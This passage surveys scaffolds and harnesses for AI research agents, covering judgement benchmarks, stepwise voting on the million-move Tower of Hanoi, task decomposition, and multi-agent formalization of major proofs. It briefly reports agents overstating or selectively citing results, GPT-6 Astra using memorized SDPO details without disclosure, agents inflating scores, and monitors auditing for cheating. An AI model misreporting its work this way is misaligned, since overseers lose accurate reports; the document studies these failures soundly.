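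Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. Owen and Bye point out that the statements weren't directly untrue. A reader would still have believed that the agent had invented something useful, so a person has to check everything.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour and found nearly the reverse. Their agents began with attractive claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them, but then overstated their negative results. Viet Nguyen, who graded the table-data paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". The results may differ from Epoch's because Epoch's agents had a score to beat, while these agents had to satisfy reviewers who would penalize a false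 claim.

As part of the scaffold, the agents sent drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and to outside reviewing programs. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave serious faults about as much weight as trivial ones. When one of the outside programs recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited it in their final reports, though the other reviewers were far less positive.

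Kirgis and colleagues warn against trusting the subagent's judgement on the basis of this evidence. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The subagent was also too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the human experts considered hopeless.

### Judgement with and without feedback

"Poor judgement" covers several abilities, and recent tests give conflicting results on how good models are at them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the raters felt confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60%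 of the time. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so that result is about two standard errors better than guessing. The labels are also expert opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models as researchers by running the experiments they propose. The model under test works on one of eight AI problems. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model keeps designing experiments this way until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor. Because it never writes the code, its score depends mostly on which experiments it chooses and what it concludes from them.

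Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, with at least two on each problem, and took the best human attempt at each as the baseline. They paid the experts to study the relevant literature beforehand. If the expert's best score took 40 hours of computing and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

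Opus 5.5 beat the experts while working unguided in the same type of basic agent loop that sent Chang's tiny model off course. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no research judgement.

Feedback is the most likely explanation for the contrast with TASTE. The researcher in TasteVal sees a score after each experiment it submits, so a bad choice wastes a few hours but teaches it something. A model that picks the worse of two proposals in TASTE never finds out. The tests also cover different decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and they measured only the last two. They say they chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check, so the result may not carry over to slower research.

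The multiplier also measures how soon a model catches up with the expert, not how far it gets afterwards. Final scores relative to the experts have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. A model that reaches a good result in fewer experiments will not necessarily find something no expert would have found.

TasteVal also offers some evidence about inflated results. The researcher never sees the final test data, and separate monitoring programs read every experiment request and every report. An automated audit found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. The tasks differ from Epoch's in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but lucky runs help an agent less when it can't see the final score or use it to choose a submission.

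### Missing direction and missing ability

One way to tell the two apart is to supply the direction and see whether the failure goes away. Giving each agent a vague assignment largely fixed the sameness of ideas. Early stopping also went away with direction, and better scoring rules can probably fix much of the inflation.

Failure to backtrack is a harder case. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could have started a subagent with an empty context window and no knowledge of the failed approaches. They used subagents constantly but rarely for this. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore, although the rule was weak. It barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. A scaffold could make the waiting period binding and force a fresh start after several rejections. The co-authors disagree on whether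 that would help because they disagree on the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see agents locked into an early conclusion. A forced restart might well fix the second problem but would do little for the first, since an agent with no better idea would arrive at the same place.

In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which is more direction than any scaffold could reasonably contain, and the model still could not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the test, and both seemed to have memorized details of SDPO in training. Astra based its method on a partial version of SDPO without disclosing it. It got the highest score of any model but fell short of the human result. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments.

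These models knew the answer, or had it in front of them, but lacked the ability to make it work well enough. Structure might partly make up for that. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works because its first tests went badly, much as the agents in the other study abandoned their hypotheses. A rule requiring it to look for a bug before dropping a published method might have saved the attempt. Nobody has tried this on the same task.

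Failure to learn from experience looks more like a limit of the models themselves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues report that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement after 30 attempts, even though the scaffold gave them a scratchpad for writing down what they had learned.

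A model might also direct its own research by designing the scaffold. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to edit the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single run and swapped rules in and out without addressing the main problems. Its edits had many of the same faults as the research the scaffold was supposed to improve.

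## Splitting a long task into small checked steps

Small errors multiply over a long project, so the obvious remedy is to check each step. Checking also makes a search far shorter, as it did for the 64-bit idea. If a result takes ten steps and a model has a one in ten chance of guessing each correctly, it will guess all ten at once about once in ten billion tries. With a reliable check after each step, it needs only about 100 single-step tries on average.

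*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the same arithmetic with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500.

Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished piece they are working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units. If the phone has a 1% chance of ringing as each part goes in, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.) A scaffold needs an evaluator that confirms each step, as the thief can confirm each dial, and a record that preserves finished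 steps, as Hora's stable units survive each phone call.

Real checks make mistakes, and these compound over many steps. Suppose the check in the ten-step example passes every right guess but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 guesses, it passes all 100 right ones and 9 of the 900 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted steps are right. The chance that all ten steps are right is then 42%. To raise that to 90%, the check could pass at most about one in 850 wrong guesses. It would have to be even stricter if right guesses were rarer.

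*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, defines a "gate" that samples answers until one passes and gives up after a set number of rejections. If each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, a gate that stops after 44 tries will abandon about 1% of the steps it could have solved.

### A million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the longest demonstration of small steps so far. It uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer had mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

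The system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model writes the next move and the resulting position, and the program passes that position to the next call, so no call includes a long history of earlier moves. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and it had no tools.

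The program discards an answer before counting it if the answer runs past 750 tokens (short pieces of text) or breaks the required format, which includes listing each of the 20 disks exactly once. In early tests, Meyerson and colleagues repaired formatting mistakes instead, but they found that a garbled answer often came from garbled reasoning. Short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000, while answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten.

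The surviving answers count as votes. The program keeps sampling answers for the same move until one has *k* more votes than any other, then plays that move. With *k* = 3, it completed the puzzle without an error.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose only two answers compete, a right one that each vote favors with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *j* wrong votes, it contains *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*j*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*. Now swap every vote. The mirror-image sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*j*+*k*). Divide one by the other and *j* cancels out, so a sequence that the right answer wins is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. Those are therefore the odds that the right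 answer wins the vote. As a probability,

chance of getting one step right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and a task of *n* steps needs that result every time:

success = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*n*)

This is approximate because more than two answers may compete. Meyerson and colleagues treat a single rival answer as the worst case, since wrong votes do less harm when they are split among several answers. For a million steps and a model that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives these results.

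| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of choosing a wrong answer at one step | Chance of a million steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | 1 in 10 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | practically zero |
| 6 | 1 in 531,000 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 81% |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% |

With a lead of three, about 1,370 of the million steps would go wrong. Each further vote of lead divides the expected number of wrong steps by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 here, so a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For a target success rate *t* and a large *n*, the required lead is approximately

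*k* ≈ (ln *n* − ln(−ln *t*)) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

rounded up. The number of steps enters only through its logarithm. At *p* = 0.9, a 90% chance of success takes a lead of 8 for a million steps and 11 for a billion. A lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes to establish, or ten votes for a lead of 8, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the task.

In the actual experiment, *p* was much higher than 0.9. If *p* is 0.999, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of finishing a million steps without error, while a lead of two gives a 37% chance.

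Voting this way works only if the pieces are small. Two long answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and long answers are rarely entirely right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, if a model gets each move right 90% of the time, having each call handle 100 moves instead of one would make the task about 25,000 times as expensive.

### Errors that agree with each other

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong vote does not make the next more likely to be wrong. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, accepting long and badly formatted answers would have led to more steps than expected where the first two votes were both wrong. Discarding those answers barely changed the average error rate but removed many of the repeated errors.

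Step 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, but only because it was still the more likely one. If the right answer has a probability below one half and a single wrong answer has the rest, more voting makes the right answer less likely to win. At *p* = 0.4, its chance of winning is 23% when the winner must lead by three votes and under 4% when the winner must lead by eight.

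Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces must swap places along a row, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces of each color. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. It tended to lose count of a long run of identical pieces and write down a board that was one piece short. With one call per move and a vote on each, it solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces per side, 16% with 12 and never with 13. The error rate on the worst step matters more than the average, which is why these 195 moves were harder than a million moves of another puzzle.

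Their remedy restores some of the context lost by splitting the task. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plays out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The program discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made and uses the rest to vote on the disputed move. This raised success with 13 pieces from zero to 76% but used nearly five times as many tokens. The improvement suggests that a task can be split into pieces that are too small.

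Extra votes from one model also add less and less when its errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the effective number of votes as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3. Prompting the model to use different strategies across attempts, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem.

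Different models can share errors too, as Song and colleagues found on science questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving weak models an equal vote probably explains part of the shortfall. On Checkers Jumping, by contrast, Pushkin and Abbé found different models mostly struggled with different moves, so a mixed group might do better there.

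### What a vote cannot find

In the million-step run, voting was the only test of whether a move was right, and a vote measures only agreement. This is a serious limitation for research, because voting selects the most common answer and a new idea is usually uncommon. If a model has the right idea once in 1,000 attempts, a vote will almost certainly reject it, whereas a test that could recognize the idea would find it after about 1,000 attempts. For discovery, the useful part of this method is checking each step, and voting is suited to the routine work around it.

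A proof is a much stronger check on a program than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs and programs in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step. In one task, Opus 5 and Fable 5 each wrote a textbook algorithm that passed all the tests another model had devised for it. But the specification treated duplicate connections in a network differently from the textbook. The bug surfaced only when the system tried to prove the program correct, got stuck and found a network on which the program failed.

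The million-step method also needs someone to know the steps already. Every prompt told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. A short computer program could already solve the puzzle easily, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, and models usually suggest this same strategy when asked. The researchers included the strategy deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from having an insight. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The experiment shows that a scaffold can make a modest model extremely reliable, but it is not evidence that a scaffold can help a model discover anything.

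### Letting the model choose the steps

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step toward removing that help. They had gpt-4.1-mini split long multiplications into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, then split those problems again, with votes along the way. This method scored 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. It was an easy test, though, because children learn how to split a multiplication in school.

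In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model split a task by writing code. The task is stored in a variable outside the context window, and the code examines it, divides it and calls a model on the pieces. They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems whose parts depend on each other.

| Percentage solved | All problems | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
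|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Model chooses the split | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 93.0 |
| Model gets hints on how to split | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |

When the model chose how to split the task, its average score rose, but its scores in mathematics and computer science fell sharply. With hints, both scores rose above their starting point, which suggests that bad splits caused the drop. The large gain in chess may come as much from running code as from splitting, since the model alone could not run code. On another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that the model often recovered from a bad first split, but the first attempt still affected the result.

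Splitting the pieces again can help or hurt, depending on the model. On a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset, GPT-5 scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. On a related task, the open model Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, which Zhang and colleagues blame on coding mistakes that spread through the calls. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, deeper splitting also lowered accuracy. Some calls stopped using the text they were supposed to search and produced constants from nuclear physics. Others produced long essays on simple questions, and single queries sometimes took more than 700 seconds.

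The best split also depends on what will solve the pieces. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trained a model to break up small programming problems in ways that suited a particular solver. The reference splits did better overall, but on one benchmark the learned splits let the solver finish about 110 of 2,000 problems that it could not finish with the reference ones. A person who writes the steps for a model may therefore choose steps that are correct but unsuited to it.

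### When the split is wrong

Splitting a task badly does more harm than getting one step wrong, because later work depends on the split. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, describes plans that look sensible step by step but lead to deadlocks or actions the agent can't undo, with fewer chances to recover as the task goes on.

In mathematics an agent can always undo a plan, if the scaffold allows it. Li and colleagues tested how much that matters on FATE-X, a set of 100 hard algebra problems. Their simpler system split any statement it couldn't prove into smaller statements, called lemmas, and had a language model judge whether each was easier than the original. If it couldn't prove a lemma, it split that too, but it never went back to change an earlier decision. Splitting alone made almost no difference. With Fable 5 the system proved 76 problems, compared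 with 77 for an ordinary coding agent, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it proved 72, compared with 70.

Maestro, their full system, proved 91 and 84. When one of its agents fails to prove a lemma, it reports what it tried, which facts it lacked and whether the lemma seems false. A coordinator that sees the whole proof then decides whether to try again, correct the lemma or scrap part of the plan.

One problem asked for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, a famous question in algebra. The construction starts with a curve, and both systems chose one that did not work. The simpler system kept splitting the lemmas that followed from its choice until it gave up. Maestro's coordinator traced two failed lemmas back to the curve and chose a new curve. It then threw out 22 lemmas, 19 of which already had proofs, kept six and added eleven. Maestro completed the proof 1.4 hours later.

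Those 19 lemmas were true and had passed the strictest check available, but they were no use with the new curve. A click from Simon's safe means that a dial is in its final position, whereas a proof checker can confirm only that a statement is true. A model can therefore collect correct steps indefinitely without getting closer to the theorem. The estimate of 100 tries for ten steps assumes a check like the safe's click. It also assumes that each step can stay fixed while the others change, but here 22 of 28 lemmas depended on a single choice.

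Other systems try to avoid committing to a bad plan. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes Quarry, which has a model propose several ways to split a proof. Quarry uses the proof checker Rocq to remove circular or malformed splits and estimates how hard the rest will be before it tries to prove anything. *QED* (2026) describes a system that can revise a proof, revise its plan, or discard the plan and start again, with a limit on attempts at each level. When it starts again, the system tells the model writing the new plan why the earlier plans failed.

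The best evidence that self-chosen steps can lead to something new comes from Maestro's results on 89 theorems from recent research papers. None of the systems had web access. Averaged over four models, ordinary coding agents proved 33 of the theorems and Maestro proved 54. One theorem that every ordinary agent failed to prove was Frankl and Wang's bound on how large a family of sets can be when every three of its members have a certain number of elements in common. The published proof relies on two earlier theorems that Lean's mathematical library lacks, but Maestro found a self-contained proof with Opus 5 and a different one with Fable 5, neither resembling the published proof. The models found the steps themselves, though people supplied the statement to prove and Lean checked the proofs.

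## Written notes and teams of agents on tasks that last for days

In the million-move puzzle, each call needed only the last move and the current position of the disks, so a few lines of text were enough to pass the task on. Research is harder to pass on because whoever continues a project has to know which ideas failed, how good the tests were and what is left to try. After a few days, that is too much for a context window. Anthropic's agents wrote about six billion tokens while putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check, which is about six thousand times what a million-token window can hold.

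When a context window fills up, the harness has to start a new one, and the model loses anything not saved elsewhere. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. An agent needs handover notes for the same reason such a team would.

### One session

Anthropic's harness used two agents. One set up the project and its records, and the other worked through the project in many separate sessions. A session of this kind goes roughly as follows:

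1. The agent starts with an empty window and a prompt that tells it where the records are. It reads the plan, which lists what is finished and what is still open, and the latest entries in the log.
2. It runs the existing tests, in case the previous session left something broken.
3. It picks one open item that it can finish before the window fills up.
4. It does the work and tests it.
5. It writes down what it tried and what happened, and marks the item as finished only if the test succeeded.
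6. It saves a version that later sessions can go back to, and stops. The harness then starts a new session at step 1.

According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, an engineer can build a working version of this pattern in an evening with a short script and one structured text file. Most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes it easier to secure, monitor and recover after a crash.

The log matters more in research than in ordinary programming because most research approaches fail, and a finished program shows only the approach that worked. Without a log, the next session may well try the failed ones again. But a log also preserves mistakes. If a weak test rules out a good idea, every later session may skip it.

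Models don't always use the whole context window, either. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it neared the limit, which some people call "context anxiety". The engineers responded by having the harness reset the context. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its earlier harness had raised the quality of long coding projects well above the baseline, but that the gains had then stopped. The next design had one agent build and a separate agent judge the result. It was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones.

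### Claude's Cycles

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it for half of all cases. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) quotes enough of the log to show how the model found its solution.

The problem is set in a block of *m* × *m* × *m* rooms, each with three coordinates *i*, *j* and *k* that run from 0 to *m* − 1. Every room has three one-way doors, one for each coordinate, and each door leads to the room where that coordinate is higher by 1, with 0 following *m* − 1. The task is to find a general rule that, for any *m* above 2, gives three round trips that each visit every room once and together use every door once. Knuth had a solution for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16, so a general rule probably existed.

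Stappers gave the model the problem in Knuth's words. He also told it to update a file called plan.md after every experiment, and not to start another until it had done so. These are some of the 31 explorations it recorded:

| Exploration | What the model tried | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple formulas for which trip takes which door | None worked |
| 2 | Brute-force search for *m* = 3 | Too slow, with 6²⁷ (about 10²¹) possibilities |
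| 15 | Sorting rooms into layers by *s*, the remainder of *i* + *j* + *k* after division by *m* | Every door leads to the next layer, which simplifies the problem |
| 20 | Simulated annealing, a kind of random search | A solution for a small case, but no general rule |
| 25 | More random search | The model concluded that it needed "pure math" |
| 27 | Turning one good trip around to get the other two | Clashes in only 3(*m* − 1) of the *m*³ rooms |
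| 29 | Analysis of those clashes | Proof that this approach could not work |
| 30 | Another look at the solution from exploration 20 | In each layer, the choice of door depends on only one coordinate |
| 31 | A program based on that pattern | Correct for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 |

The session took about an hour. Stappers then ran the program for every odd *m* up to 101, and it worked each time. The rule for the first trip is short:

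- In layer *s* = 0, raise *i* if *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*.
- In layer *s* = *m* − 1, raise *k* if *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*.
- In all other layers, raise *k* if *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*.

The model had tested this rule but not proved it, so Knuth proved it. He noticed that *i* changes only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1, so the trip must finish with one value of *i* before it moves to the next. While *i* is 0, *k* goes up by 2 each time the trip returns to layer 0. Counting in twos around a circle of *m* numbers reaches all of them if *m* is odd, so the trip visits every room with *i* = 0. (If *m* were even, it would reach only half.) Similar arguments cover the other values of *i* and the other two trips. Knuth also proved that exactly 760 rules of this general form work for all odd *m*. Any of them would have solved the problem, though the model still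 had to work out where to look.

The model made the discovery itself, since nobody told it to use layers or to go back to exploration 20. It is less certain how much plan.md helped, because nobody reran the problem without it. A log makes it easier to return to a result from ten explorations earlier, but after less than an hour that result may still have been in the model's context window.

The model also kept failing to update the file. Stappers had written the instruction partly in capitals and added "No exceptions", yet he had to repeat it after every two or three programs. As in the data curation study, the model tended to drift from an instruction that nothing enforced. A harness could have enforced it by blocking the next experiment until the file had changed. Stappers also had to restart the model when it stopped on random errors, and some earlier results were lost.

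When Stappers asked for a rule for even *m*, the same method failed. The model got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. In another attempt of about four hours, it spent the last part speeding up its search instead of looking for a rule. It made better progress after Stappers suggested a solver from Google, but it did not finish.

Other people got further with other models. Ho Boon Suan obtained a rule for even *m* of 8 or more from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that he says he didn't have to edit. Keston Aquino-Michaels found a much simpler rule by working with a GPT agent and a Claude agent that shared data. These attempts changed both the model and the method, so they don't show which made the difference. Knuth's page *Recent News* (2026) credits GPT 5.4 with three later improvements to another of his notes,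 with Stappers and Tomas Rokicki as coaches.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Several agents can also share one record. In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting its proof so that Lean could check every step. The theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive integers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected the formalization to take years, but the agents finished it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean.

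Their early attempts failed. Anthropic says the agents had some success at first but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the record mattered, though it was not a controlled experiment.

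DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, describes the system's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement has its own "card". An agent that takes a card can prove the statement outright, or it can split the statement into smaller ones, prove that these imply the original, and post each as a new card for any agent to take. Prove2Me marks the original as proved once all the smaller ones are. On the last evening, an agent proved the final open statement, and within seconds Prove2Me marked the statements above it as proved, up to Fermat's Last Theorem.

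A proof on a card relies only on the smaller statements, not on their proofs, so an agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. This lets many agents work at once, but the lemma may turn out to be false. Lean rejects bad proofs but does not detect when an unproved lemma is false, so the agents assigned to prove it could fail indefinitely.

Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes several false statements that they caught this way. On the last day, one reviewer approved a lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, but another agent computed that case and found a counterexample.

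Even when every card in a tree passes its own check, the whole tree still needs checking because the proofs could, for example, rely on each other in a circle. That evening, one agent warned the staff not to call the theorem formalized yet. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and the day after that it built them as one Lean project. An independent version of Lean's core checker also accepted the proof, and another tool confirmed that it proved the intended theorem.

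People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. But the agents built on a great deal of human work. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, used Lean's mathematical library, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects.

The agents were poor at judging how long the work would take, much like those that Kirgis and colleagues studied. On the fifth morning, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that night. Another step, which they had estimated at "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes. Such estimates would have been a poor basis for assigning work in a harness.

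Working on separate cards also led to a lot of duplication. In an assessment Anthropic asked it to write, the model counted about a fifth of all lines in the proof files as exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean and its library, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a more reusable result from November 2026, in which a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry became one library of about 16 million lines that other proofs can import.

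*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second Fermat run, without Prove2Me or a researcher steering it. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and they all shared a general-purpose database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long.

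The original structure may still have been necessary. The 1,000 agents ran on a newer model and received a sketch of the route to the theorem, 59 milestones along the way, and 47 lemmas that the August run had proved. Much of the planning was therefore already done. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. But the rerun suggests that a good shared record doesn't have to be built specially for mathematics.

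### The enormous theorem

The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are the mathematical description of symmetry, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups, the pieces from which every finite group is built. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines of Lean.

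People played a larger part here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of whom worked on the mathematics. The team gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones, based on 139 papers and books. The project page now lists 715. According to a Chinese press account, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was split further into about 380 small tasks.

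Both projects followed known proofs, so they are better evidence about agents' ability to complete long tasks than about their ability to make discoveries. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, similarly says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

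The classification project did produce some new mathematics, because part of the known proof was wrong. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the work had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for a particular group. The project team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem, drawing on a theory Solomon had published in 1976. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), another Chinese press account, credits the agents with helping to construct the theorem. Formalization had shown the team exactly where a new idea was needed, which researchers rarely know.

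A team at Tsinghua University had been working on the same classification with its own system, FormaTheoria. By August 2026 it had formalized four of the major theorems in about 994,000 lines. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a "proof map" that records failed routes as well as finished lemmas, so that the system doesn't repeat them. If the system finds something doubtful in the literature, it stops and passes the question to a person. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days, during which it had to condense its context hundreds of times.

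### When more agents help

FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time, which made it 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. Part of its proof network contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies in that part has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, and agents could not start on one until everything it depended on was finished, even an unlimited team would be at most 66 times as fast as a single agent (30,298 divided by 458). Letting agents use unproved lemmas, as Prove2Me did, removes much of that waiting but makes catching false lemmas more important.

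Many tasks are harder to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents don't communicate.
- In a centralized team, one agent coordinates the others.
- In a decentralized team, the agents deal with each other directly.
- A hybrid team combines a coordinator with direct contact.

The study covered 260 combinations of team, model and task, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and amount of computing. This matters because a team may do better simply by making more calls to the model.

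The largest gain over a single agent was about 81%, on financial analysis, where agents could look into different parts of a question separately. The largest loss was about 70%, on a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, so the agents had to spend effort keeping each other informed and had less left for the plan. Google Research's summary of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reports that more capable models generally scored higher, but that using a team could still raise or lower the score. The benchmark tasks are much shorter than an 11-day proof, and the models tested are now about a year old.

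A newer paper, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), measured how many tokens teams of different sizes used to build web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total rose. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so a larger team could still be worth the extra cost if it built something better.

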